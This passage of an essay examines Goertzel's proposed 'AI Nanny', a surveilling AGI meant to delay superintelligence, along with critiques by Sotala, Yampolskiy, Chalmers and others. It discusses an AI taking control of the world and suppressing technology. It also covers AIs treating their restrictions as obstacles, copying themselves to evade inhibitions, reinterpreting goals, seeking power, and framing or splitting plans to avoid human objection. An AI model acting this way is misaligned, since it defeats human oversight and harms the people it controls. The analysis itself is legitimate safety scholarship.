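# Goertzel's AI Nanny Proposal and Sotala and Yampolskiy's Objections

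## What Goertzel proposed and how the survey judged it

The AI Nanny is a hypothetical machine, somewhat more intelligent than any human, that would watch over the whole planet and delay more powerful AI until people had worked out how to create it well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed it in 2011 and 2012 as the least bad way through a dangerous period of technological change. In a survey of responses to AI risk, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy found the idea promising but were unsure how much easier it would be to define the AI Nanny's goals than those of an AI with more freedom to act.

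Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, so even a very strong chess program does not count. Superintelligence is AI far more intelligent than any human. The idea of a "singularity" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each generation could then build a more intelligent one, and people would soon be unable to predict the changes. "Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI that stays beneficial to humans even while it improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that building such a system first was humanity's safest course. Goertzel thought that nobody had any idea how to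 build one, and proposed the AI Nanny instead.

### Chalmers's defeaters and the 2012 paper

Goertzel (2011) set out the design and most of the argument in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an essay for H+ Magazine. His academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), followed within months. It was one of several commentaries prompted by a talk on the singularity that the philosopher David Chalmers gave at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. In his *Introduction* to the resulting collection, Uziel Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed at one of the closing parties that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, with commentaries from several disciplines and a reply from Chalmers. The commentaries filled two issues, and Goertzel's appeared in the first.

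In *The Singularity* (2010), the article under discussion, Chalmers argues that AI of at least human level will exist within centuries. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+), and soon after that superintelligence (AI++), which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. The motivational ones are disinclination, where people or machines could build a more intelligent successor but do not care to, and active prevention, where somebody stops the work by legal, financial or military means.

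Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all. He also doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. When he raised the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to stop the research, since stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. But he allowed that if the first AI+ did not greatly value creating still more intelligent AI, existing AI+ systems might control any later one that did, and so prevent superintelligence.

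In his paper, Goertzel starts from Chalmers's motivational defeaters and explores one way they might come about, in which people deliberately build a mildly superhuman AI to prevent or delay the singularity. In the abstract, he allows for two kinds of AI Nanny, one that forestalls the singularity forever and one that delays it until humanity understands how to bring it about in a positive way. In his 2011 essay, he had argued only for the temporary kind.

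### The design

Goertzel sketches an AGI perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. On Chalmers's scale that makes it an AI+, well short of superintelligence. He connects it to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world. He also gives it control of a very large force of robots, with links to home and building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. The AGI could therefore find out what people were building and physically intervene.

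The AI Nanny would have explicit goals and a mechanism for choosing the actions it calculates will best achieve them. Goertzel expected that turning an AGI into a Nanny would be manageable if the AGI already had explicit goals, as in the kind of system he was working on. He conceded that it might be harder if the designers had closely copied the human brain and only weakly understood how the AGI represented things.

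The Nanny would have seven preprogrammed goals. Two of them would strongly inhibit it from modifying its preprogrammed goals and from rapidly modifying its general intelligence, which leaves room for slow improvement. Another would require it to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water, housing and computers. A further goal would have it stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.

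The remaining two goals tie the Nanny to human opinion. It would be strongly inhibited from taking actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would also be required to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest it may be misinterpreting its goals.

No item on this list mentions the singularity. The delay that the proposal is meant to achieve would have to come from the policing mandate and the limit on the Nanny's own intelligence. The policing mandate is also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, since it covers any technology that could hinder the Nanny. Goertzel did not rank the seven goals. If a strong majority of people opposed suppressing an invention that the Nanny classed as a threat, two of its goals would conflict, and the sketch contains no rule for choosing between them.

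Goertzel said the list was not a specification, so it would be unfair to judge it strictly as one. He called the sketch highly simplified and idealised, and expected that a real Nanny might lack some of these features and have others instead. He meant to indicate a general class of systems that humanity might build. He did choose the metaphor carefully, because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

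### The argument and the alternatives

Goertzel asked his readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists, and to consider what they could do now and what they could do after another couple of decades of accelerating progress. His case for a Nanny rests on five premises, paraphrased below.

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if someone wanted to (empirical).
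2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources (empirical).
3. People will increasingly lack the capability to monitor technology worldwide and head off radically dangerous events (empirical).
4. Creating an AI Nanny is a significantly easier technological problem than creating something with a predictably high probability of launching a positive singularity (empirical).
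5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable (normative).

Goertzel thought all of the empirical premises were likely but not certain. He drew the first three from recent social and technological trends, and called the claim about relative difficulty commonsensical given current science, mathematics and engineering. He concluded that trying to build a Nanny is "probably a good idea". He treated whether anyone could succeed as a separate question, though he thought a couple of decades might be enough if people made a serious effort.

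The premises about runaway technology support having some guardian with more than human powers of oversight. They do not by themselves favour a Nanny over a Friendly superintelligence, so that choice depends on the claim about the relative difficulty of building them. The objection to permanent constraint explains why the guardian should be temporary, and it applies equally to the eternal version that Goertzel allowed for in 2012. The list has no premise about how much harm a defective Nanny could do. Goertzel addressed this only in his answers to complaints, where he admitted that the project would be risky and insisted that the proper test was whether it was better than the alternatives.

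So the case for an AI Nanny depends a good deal on how bad the alternatives are. One was relinquishment, or giving up dangerous lines of technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed a "fine-grained" form that would drop only the dangerous parts. Goertzel replied that government regulators are too slow and unsophisticated to manage this, and that enforcement gets harder as destruction takes fewer resources, so fine-grained relinquishment would probably need a Nanny to enforce it. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt. Goertzel objected that powerful states and companies compete with each other, and that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely take advantage of the opportunity instead of stopping too.

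Sotala and Yampolskiy also did not consider relinquishment viable, and they found no precedent for anyone permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology. McKibben had cited China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's of firearms in the 1600s. They replied that neither renunciation lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War.

Goertzel objected that dangerous technologies would arrive well before Friendly AI could protect against them. Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI included systems whose goals would stay friendly through repeated self-modification, and a special AI that would work out an integrated system of values for humanity. Goertzel thought these would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, while human-level AI, molecular assemblers and synthetic organisms seemed reachable through moderate breakthroughs and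 ordinary engineering. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) went further and judged it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness, but they denied that the only options left were to restrict AGI or to develop it with no idea of what would follow.

Another option came from Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, who held that AI would probably make humanity obsolete and that people should adopt a philosophy that treats this as desirable. Goertzel answered that nothing guarantees worthy successors, and that things might go wrong in a way that wiped out all life and intelligence on Earth.

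In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to commentators, Chalmers raised a problem that he said Goertzel had not considered. He wrote that a Nanny is "certainly much more difficult" to build than a regular AI at the same level of intelligence. By the time anyone finishes a Nanny at level *n*, somebody else can be expected to have a regular AI at level *n* + 1, making the Nanny obsolete. A coordinated worldwide Manhattan Project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this. Chalmers doubted that such coordination was feasible, and he warned that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He still concluded that the idea "deserves serious consideration".

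Chalmers's argument can hold even if Goertzel's premise about difficulty is true, because they made different comparisons. Goertzel compared the Nanny with an AI that would reliably launch a good singularity, whereas Chalmers compared it with an AI whose builders take no special trouble over its purpose. The Nanny could easily be simpler to build than the first and harder than the second. Chalmers also assumed, without arguing for it, that the extra work on a Nanny takes at least as long as rivals need to climb a level. But a supporter of the Nanny has to show that the delay would be shorter than that, or that the Nanny project would start with a large lead.

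Goertzel described himself as a rebel and a nonconformist who hates bosses and bureaucracies. He said his own Nanny idea irritated him and conceded that it is odious, but he defended it by comparing it with government. He argued that people in the Stone Age managed without a government because they were few and their technologies were not very dangerous, while people now need one, offensive as it is, because the alternative is rule by armed gangs. He added that he would not have written the essay at 22, but by 44 he had come to accept compromise. He ended with "a call to brains", asking more people to think about how a Nanny might work and what might be better.

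### The survey's verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed Goertzel's proposal in a survey that aimed to collect and organise everything people had proposed for dealing with catastrophic risk from AGI. They meant it as a guide to the field for newcomers and veterans, and added short comments of their own. A public draft by Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser came first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published the finished survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, as a technical report in 2013, and Sotala announced it as the first comprehensive survey of its kind. The journal *Physica Scripta* later published a 33-page version, in which Sotala and Yampolskiy thank Goertzel, among many others, for comments. The passage on the Nanny is essentially the same in the technical report and the journal version.

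Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into three groups: actions by society, such as regulation; external constraints on what an AGI can do; and internal constraints, which make an AGI safe through its own design. They place the "AGI Nanny", as they call it, in the internal group, even though its whole function is to constrain other machines from outside. Their discussion of AGIs that police one another helps explain why. They remark that this arrangement is useful only if the police themselves have goals compatible with human ones, which again depends on internal design. They add that builders might give a Nanny its values by programming in an ethical theory, by imitating the processes that produce human morality, or by some mixture of the two.

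Sotala and Yampolskiy's brief description of the Nanny covers the surveillance, the robots, the fight against disease and poverty, the suppression of threatening technologies and the eventual handover. It omits the two inhibitions on self-modification, the inhibition against actions a strong majority would oppose, and the Nanny's mandate to be open-minded about whether it has misinterpreted its goals. The last two are Goertzel's main provisions in case the builders get the goals slightly wrong, but Sotala and Yampolskiy do not address them when they express doubt about the goals.

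Sotala and Yampolskiy then report three problems that Goertzel and Pitt raised. The Nanny would have to come to power ethically. It might behave unpredictably despite its builders' best efforts. A dramatically self-improving AGI might also be easier to create than a more constrained Nanny, a concern close to Chalmers's.

Sotala and Yampolskiy write that once in control, a Nanny would need precisely specified goals, so that it would stop other AGIs from taking over without itself harming human interests. They find it unclear to what extent those goals would be easier to define than the goals of a more free-acting AGI. They write that the idea overall "seems to have promise", but that it is unclear whether anyone can make it work.

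Judging by the rest of the survey, this praise is weaker than it sounds. The medium-term proposals Sotala and Yampolskiy find most promising are regulation, merging humans with machines, confining AGIs, building AGIs that only answer questions, and building in motivational weaknesses that make an AGI easier to control. For the long term they favour AGIs that learn human values and AGIs with human-like architectures. The Nanny is on neither list, and in their closing review it appears only in the table of all proposals. It ranks above relinquishment, which they reject, and below everything they recommend. When they revised the survey for a book in 2017, they added newer ideas and still assessed the Nanny separately, but again did not single it out as promising.

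Sotala and Yampolskiy say they cannot tell how much easier a Nanny's goals would be to define than a Friendly AI's, and they leave open that the goals could be "a good deal easier" to define. Other writers claim that a Nanny would be as hard to build as Friendly AI, but Sotala and Yampolskiy do not.

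## Whether an AI Nanny would be easier to build than Friendly AI

Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubt about the Nanny's goals arises because it must both stop other AGIs and leave people unharmed, and these two jobs conflict. A machine whose only goal was to prevent rival AGIs could wreck every chip factory, or lock up everyone able to write the software. To rule out such methods, the builders have to define harm to people, which is a large part of what makes Friendly AI hard. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument that existing moral theories are all too simple to hand to a powerful machine. One that maximised the satisfaction of preferences, for instance, might alter people's brains to make their desires as easy as possible to satisfy. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are, like Goertzel's seven goals, a short list of rules in ordinary English. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that Asimov's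 laws are too ambiguous to implement, and that they contradict each other in many situations once defined exactly.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's own survey offers some support for the view that a Nanny would be easier to build. In their conclusion, they want to guarantee only some very basic values, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, preserving humanity and not forcibly reprogramming brains. A Nanny might need little more than that, since it would only have to keep the present world going for a couple of centuries, without identifying the best possible future. If so, Goertzel made the job harder than necessary by adding mandates to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, because a machine with those goals has to intervene in nearly everything. A Nanny that only policed technology would have fewer goals that its designers could get wrong.

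### The claim that a Nanny is "FAI-complete"

Sotala and Yampolskiy support their doubt by citing a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Salamon went further and suspected that the Nanny was "FAI-complete" or nearly so. LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines a problem as FAI-complete in its entry *FAI-complete* if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. According to the entry, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds that every safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete, even an AI that only answers questions. If people could ask such an AI what they should do and get the right answer, its builders would already have solved the problem of creating Friendly AI.

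A Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, so this general claim does not settle how hard one would be to build. Muehlhauser and Salamon also argued more specifically that the builders would have to specify the Nanny's goals, and that those goals would have to stay stable under radical self-modification.

Goertzel's essay had already drawn a similar response on LessWrong. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, suggested that anyone able to create a Nanny could probably also create a full Friendly AI, and asked whether this reasoning was mistaken. In the highest-scoring reply, Vladimir Nesov judged the Nanny "even harder", arguing that the usual difficulties apply about as strongly and that its builders must also get one specific wish granted. This claim is stronger than FAI-completeness, which doesn't settle which of the two takes more work to build.

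ChrisHallquist (2012) complained in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* that the significance of the claim depends on what "Friendly AI" means. One definition was an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. Muehlhauser and Salamon defined it as an AI with a stable and desirable utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes so that the AI can choose between them. ChrisHallquist could make sense of their remarks on the Nanny only by assuming a still narrower definition, an AI whose utility function comes close to an ideal extrapolation of human values. On the broadest definition, any Nanny that works well is a Friendly AI, so a builder learns nothing from the claim about how hard the work is, but on the narrowest the claim is substantial and needs an argument.

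Muehlhauser replied in the comments on *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* that he and Salamon had said only that the Nanny *may* be FAI-complete. If it is, he wrote, it would really be full-blown Friendly AI, even if it did not sound like that when Goertzel described it in English. ChrisHallquist answered that this conflated the claim that anyone who can build a Nanny can build Friendly AI with the claim that anyone who has built a Nanny has built Friendly AI. Somebody might know how to build both and still choose the Nanny. The claim about ability, if true, would undermine Goertzel's case, since nobody could then build a Nanny without also being able to build Friendly AI.

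### Whether the goals would stay the same

Goertzel's design seems at first to avoid the worry about self-modification. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent, whereas the Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence. This was Goertzel's main reason for thinking the Nanny would be easier to build. When somebody told him it would be harder than a self-improving AGI that stays friendly, he called the idea "wholly implausible". He thought keeping goals intact through radical self-improvement was a hard philosophical and technical problem, and that whoever solved it would then face engineering problems that nobody can yet foresee. He also saw a huge and almost surely irreducible uncertainty in making something massively more intelligent than oneself. He considered the Nanny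 "merely" a very difficult, very large science and engineering project.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that inhibitions of this kind would hold. They warn that an AGI might treat a programmed restriction as another problem to solve in pursuing its goals. It might come to want to remove its disinclination to improve itself, and if that desire were stronger than the disinclination, it would eventually prevail. Even an AGI that kept the disinclination might get around it by making a copy of itself that lacked it. They allow that such limits could help control less sophisticated AGIs. A Nanny as far above humans as humans are above apes may be too sophisticated for the limits to work.

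In answer to a related complaint, Goertzel argued that nothing would push the Nanny to change. He wrote that power's tendency to corrupt people is a fact about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems. He also dismissed Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel considered the argument mainly evolutionary and thought it applied only to an AI competing with rough equals. But as Sotala and Yampolskiy present it, Omohundro's argument rests on standard microeconomic theory. More resources and intelligence help with nearly any goal, so an efficient agent has a reason to acquire them whether or not it has rivals. A Nanny ordered to abolish disease and watch the whole planet would do both jobs better if it were more intelligent. The builders would have to judge correctly how strong to make the inhibition so that it outweighed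 that incentive for two centuries.

The meaning of the goals can also shift without deliberate self-modification. Replying to Althaus, the commenter jimrandomh pointed out that a Nanny's values could drift as the world changed, along with the definitions the Nanny used to interpret it. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Suppose an AGI accepts that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly, for the sake of some other good, if that person will die within a microsecond anyway. If the AGI could redefine millennia as seconds, the rule would permit killing almost anyone, even though its wording had not changed. Several terms in Goertzel's list could be reinterpreted in the same way, including "threaten", "involuntary" and "scarcity", and so could the 200-year limit on the Nanny's rule.

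Goertzel and Pitt recommended letting an AGI's understanding of its goals change to some extent. In the AGI they describe, the designers set a few top goals, the system derives subgoals from them, and one of the top goals is to expand its understanding of the others. They would embed each goal in a network of related concepts, which makes the goal harder to remove but also shapes its meaning. Some change in understanding is probably unavoidable in a machine that learns, and a Nanny that could never refine its idea of harm would also be dangerous. But if the system's understanding of its goals can change, a ban on editing them fixes only their wording.

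A stricter safeguard would be formal verification, in which the AGI changes its program only after proving that the change will preserve its goals. Goertzel had proposed a similar design, called GOLEM, that would change itself only in ways it predicted would better serve its original goal. He argued that it would either keep pursuing that goal or stop acting. Sotala and Yampolskiy regard formal verification as the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, but they think it might be impossible for something like respect for human values. They note that attackers have broken implementations of cryptographic protocols that had been proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that did not hold in practice. A slowly changing Nanny would have less to verify than a Friendly AI, but somebody would still have to write its goals in a form that a proof could use.

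### What a strong majority would oppose

One of the Nanny's goals shows how much work that would be. The Nanny is supposed to avoid any action that a strong majority of people would reject if they knew the results beforehand. Suppose it finds a laboratory designing a chip that would speed up drug research but also make superintelligence easier to build, and the Nanny could secretly ruin the project. Hardly anyone has heard of the laboratory, so there is no public opinion to look up.

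The Nanny first has to predict the consequences of ruining the project, including which drugs would go undiscovered. It also has to decide what people "know" in the imagined case. They might know only that a chip project will fail, or they might also know about the drugs and the Nanny's estimate of the danger, which they can't check. Then it has to predict whether a strong majority of several billion people, given that knowledge, would oppose ruining the project.

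This is close to what Sotala and Yampolskiy call value learning, in which an AGI works out what people value and acts on the result. They prefer it to other ways of programming in ethics because it considers whether humanity would have endorsed an action "if it had known the consequences", which is nearly Goertzel's wording. They rank value learning among the most important approaches to work on, but give several reasons why it remains unsolved. People's desires change over time and are often inconsistent. People also have desires about their desires, like an addict who wants a drug and wishes not to want it. There may be several valid ways to work out what people would think if they knew more, with no objective grounds for choosing one. Modelling everyone's values as they develop could take an enormous amount of computing power. The AGI would also have to behave safely before it had finished,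 which is a particular problem if it already controls the world's robots.

Goertzel's goal is easier than full value learning in some respects, because it works as a veto. The Nanny would only have to recognise plans that would meet with wide opposition, rather than find the future that humanity would like best. Many of the worst plans are easy to recognise. For example, predicting that people would object to mass imprisonment doesn't require a theory of value. A strong majority is also a more workable standard than unanimity, which Sotala and Yampolskiy reject for large groups because anyone who stood to lose could block a decision. However, the veto would not protect a minority whose ruin most people would accept.

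The Nanny might also ask people what they want. Goertzel and Pitt thought that people, not a machine, should work out their collective values by talking to each other with the help of better internet tools. For the time being, they suggested asking people directly about real and hypothetical situations. Public consultation is not much use for covert action against a secret laboratory, and jimrandomh expected trouble even where the Nanny could consult people. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how it is presented, and the Nanny would be presenting it. Some plans would be too complicated for anyone to understand, and the Nanny could divide others into innocent-looking pieces. If most people came to trust the Nanny, they might not object to anything. Jimrandomh saw some merit in Goertzel's idea, but thought that an AI with capped intelligence and full control of the world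 would pose most of the same difficulties as a Friendly AI, and that a cap made more sense as a shorter step in development and testing.

These loopholes are dangerous mainly if the Nanny treats the veto as an obstacle to its other goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI might treat programmed restrictions this way.

### Explicit goals and trained networks

Goertzel divided the complaint that the research is too hard into two parts, "AGI is hard" and "Nannifying an AGI is hard". On the first, he cited a survey of experts at a 2009 conference, which suggested that many thought human-level AGI possible within a few decades. Friendly AI needs an AGI too, so the comparison between the two projects depends on whether it is easier to turn an AGI into a Nanny than into a Friendly AI.

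Goertzel's argument relied on architectures with explicit goals, such as LIDA, MicroPsi and his own open-source project, OpenCog. Goertzel and Pitt were more cautious, writing that an explicit goal system does not guarantee that an AGI will pursue the goals in it, because other processes in the system might sometimes work against them. OpenCog deliberately combined goal-directed activity with spontaneous activity. Its goals at the time were modest. Characters in a virtual world tried to satisfy demands for energy, certainty and the company of other agents, and the researchers had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness. OpenCog therefore provided little evidence about how an order to suppress threatening technologies would work.

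Goertzel's intuition was that advanced AGI would probably first arise from an explicitly goal-oriented system. The leading AI systems of 2026 are instead neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training and contain no list of goals that an engineer could edit. Goertzel conceded that a poorly understood AGI might be harder to turn into a Nanny, and that is now the kind to expect. Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts about rewarding an AGI for the right behaviour also apply here. Such an AGI may behave correctly in tests for reasons very unlike a human's, then behave unexpectedly in a situation that differs enough from the tests, such as taking charge of the planet. Trained networks remove Goertzel's reason for thinking that turning an AGI into a Nanny would be manageable. They also make Friendly AI harder, so they do not show that the Nanny is the more difficult of the two.

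### How much easier it would have to be

Goertzel saw the Nanny as easier to build than Friendly AI partly because he held the two projects to different standards. He and Pitt objected that a proof of friendliness would probably require dramatic advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. Goertzel did not ask for such a proof for the Nanny. When critics said that nobody could specify its goals precisely, he called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he wanted people to get a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. Friendly AI would also be easier to build if it were held to this looser standard, and a Nanny that required a proof would need many of the same definitions.

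Goertzel and Pitt also conceded it was unclear whether a Nanny would be easier to create than an "unpredictably and dramatically self-improving" AGI. They were comparing a Nanny with a reckless project, so the concession does not contradict Goertzel's premise about Friendly AI. But it matters for the race that Chalmers described. Goertzel and Pitt thought similar technology might work for either project, and they imagined a Nanny team competing with a hastier team working from its own copy of the same code.

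A rough inequality shows how much depends on the difficulty. If an unsafe Nanny counts as a total loss, the Nanny route is better only if

P(safe Nanny) × P(good outcome after the delay) > P(good outcome without a Nanny)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Nanny has a 0.5 chance of being safe, that the chance of a good outcome after the delay is 0.6, and that the chance without a Nanny is 0.2. Building the Nanny then gives a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 chance of a good outcome, which is better than going without one. If the chance of a safe Nanny is only 0.25, building it gives 0.15, which is worse. The two options are equal when the chance of a safe Nanny is one in three, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's uncertainty about the goals could easily include values above and below that.

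Now suppose that the Nanny is as hard to build as Friendly AI, so the same builders have the same chance *p* of success with either, and that success with Friendly AI guarantees a good outcome. The chance of a good outcome is then *p* if they build Friendly AI directly and 0.6*p* if they build the Nanny first, so the Nanny route is worse whatever *p* is. It would be better only if the Nanny were more than one and two-thirds times as likely to succeed as Friendly AI.

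If the Nanny team lost the race to a hastier team, the world would be roughly where it would have been without a Nanny project, unless the project had helped the hastier team. Suppose the Nanny team finishes first only half the time, with a 0.30 chance of a good outcome when it does. Suppose also that when it loses, its published code has cut the chance of a good outcome from 0.2 to 0.05. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, which is lower than the 0.2 chance without the project.

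## How it would gain power and police the world

A newly built Nanny, even one with good goals, would control nothing, and the governments, armies and companies it is meant to police would not have agreed to obey it. Goertzel and Pitt raised this problem in a parenthesis, asking "how would the AGI Nanny come to power, in an ethical way?", but did not answer it. They saw no reason in principle why the scenario could not succeed, and soon moved on to other ways of keeping AGI development slow. Just before introducing the Nanny, they noted that an all-powerful world government could also enforce slow development, but that history shows such arrangements tend to have downsides.

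Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat this worry, but they assess the Nanny only after it has taken control, so they do not discuss how it could take control ethically.

### Installing it

Critics told Goertzel that setting up a Nanny would take a world government. He replied that it would, "sort of", and described two routes he found conceivable. Some party could build and install the Nanny without asking permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more than they do today. He thought the world was moving unevenly towards greater unity, and that cooperation would become much easier once leaders saw how dangerous advancing technology was.

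The unilateral route could start a war. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) consider a first AI built in the United States that has to stop China from making another. They write that this could be an act of war under international law, and that a country that saw it coming might launch a nuclear strike to prevent it. They compare the project to nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's imagined Doomsday bomb, which could kill all of humanity, and say that building such a bomb would be more provocative than a nuclear attack. They were discussing a rapidly self-improving AI, but a rival government would have much the same reason to fear a Nanny that was about to take charge of its robots and factories. The rival would have no way to check any promise by the builders to be impartial and give up control later.

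The cooperative route avoids this danger, but Goertzel's other arguments make it look unlikely. He rejected relinquishment because he expected China and Russia to exploit an American halt. With Pitt, he imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that human-level AGI was within reach. They argued that some countries would then race ahead while politicians negotiated, and that a country breaking a ban would be much harder to catch than one testing nuclear weapons. Unlike a ban, a joint Nanny would eventually enforce the agreement itself. But Goertzel thought a Nanny might take a couple of decades to build, and until then each government would have to trust the others not to run a secret project.

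Sotala and Yampolskiy report opposite opinions on whether AGI would make governments cooperate. Carl Shulman argued that it would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual, while Mark Gubrud argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. Turchin and colleagues suggest a mixed route, in which most countries join peacefully and then force any "rogue states" to join. Those states would be coerced as in the unilateral route, but by more countries. Turchin and colleagues think countries might give up their sovereignty if, for example, an AI-based computer virus had devastated their infrastructure.

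Even countries that had joined the project might fear that its developers would secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel admitted this was possible, but answered that developers would have good reason not to try, because anyone who suspected them would probably capture and torture them for the password. This might deter them while they were building the Nanny, but once it was running, developers with a working override would have an army of robots to protect them. Developers who had installed no override could also be captured on suspicion alone.

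His other answer was that an open, international and democratic project would make an override less likely. Goertzel and Pitt argued that outsiders can find faults in public code, and that outsiders can subvert or attack a closed group, whose members may also defect for money or power. They admitted that malicious people could copy an open project and use it to make something terribly dangerous. Openness therefore helps the rival projects that the Nanny is supposed to prevent. It also suits only the cooperative route, since a party that planned to install a Nanny without permission would be very unlikely to publish its code.

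### Watching the world

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss mass surveillance as a way to enforce rules on AGI and mention the Nanny as one version of it. They write that large-scale surveillance is ethically problematic and faces major political resistance, and they think the public is unlikely to support a far-reaching network because of AGI risk alone. The amount of surveillance needed depends on how easily people could develop AGI in secret. Several writers thought AGI would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect.

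Goertzel answered a different complaint, that the surveillance technology would be too hard to build. He said it was advancing very fast for reasons unrelated to a Nanny. He recommended *The Transparent Society*, in which the science fiction writer David Brin argues that everybody will soon be able to see what everybody else is doing. Sotala and Yampolskiy also saw a strong trend towards a "surveillance society", and thought that if one developed anyway, it might be possible to use it to police AGI. If they are right, most of the cameras might be in place before a Nanny is built, but people could still object to letting it use them.

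Brin's society also differs from Goertzel's in who watches whom. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare Brin's idea with "sousveillance", in which private individuals document their own lives and watch the authorities to protect civil liberties. Goertzel's sketch connects the Nanny to the world's surveillance systems but includes no way for people to watch the Nanny.

A machine might be less intrusive than human watchers. Shulman suggested machine inspectors that could look at everything but report only treaty violations, so that states could admit them without revealing secrets. A Nanny could treat private homes the same way. The philosopher Mark Walker warned that people would sabotage a surveillance system that violated their privacy too much, and suggested automatically editing out images of people while leaving in images of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such editing could not be done effectively,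 because researchers have identified people in many supposedly anonymous datasets. A Nanny that never passed its recordings to humans would avoid that problem, but people would have to trust that no human could see the recordings, which is harder if there might be a secret override.

### Recognising and stopping a dangerous project

Even with perfect surveillance, the Nanny would have to tell which projects were dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that there is no clear way to define dangerous AGI, and they cite Goertzel and Pitt, who argue that no sharp line divides AGI from narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of task. Goertzel and Pitt described a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests to distinguish the two but reached no definitive conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt also asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be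 before a government banned it, and how anyone would stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with more effective machine-learning code.

Goertzel and Pitt used these examples to argue that governments would not manage to ban AGI, but a Nanny would face many of the same borderline cases. It would have an advantage over a legislature, though, because it could judge each project separately, as an expert would, without needing a rule clear enough to write into law.

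Goertzel relied on this kind of judgement when asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology more intelligent than itself and stop it in time. He replied that the Nanny would be significantly more intelligent than people, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is reasonable for people working without help, but people would have AI tools of their own, so the gap between them and the Nanny might be much smaller than the analogy implies. Chimps also do not build anything more intelligent than their supervisor, which was the danger Goertzel had been asked about. Finally, the supervisor already knows which of the chimps' projects could hurt somebody, but nobody has ever seen a superintelligence being built, so the Nanny would have to predict which methods lead to one.

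The Nanny would also have to identify and stop dangerous projects before they took off, when they would be hardest to tell from harmless research. It is inhibited from rapidly increasing its own intelligence, so a rival without that inhibition could overtake it. Goertzel and Pitt saw a similar weakness in another proposal, a community of AGIs that correct any member whose ethics go wrong. If one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the others, they might be powerless to stop it. Their version of the Nanny would forcibly prevent anything that "seemed to be leading" to premature advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology or radical brain enhancement, and otherwise leave science fairly free.

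The Nanny was supposed to protect some of the research that looked dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt thought people would have to revise their ideas about AGI ethics at each stage, using what they learned from increasingly intelligent systems. If the Nanny banned those systems, people might never learn how to create superintelligence safely, but if it allowed them, it would have to decide how far each experiment could go. Neither Goertzel's essay nor his paper with Pitt explains how the Nanny would decide, or how much force it could use against a laboratory or army that refused to stop.

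### A less intelligent Nanny

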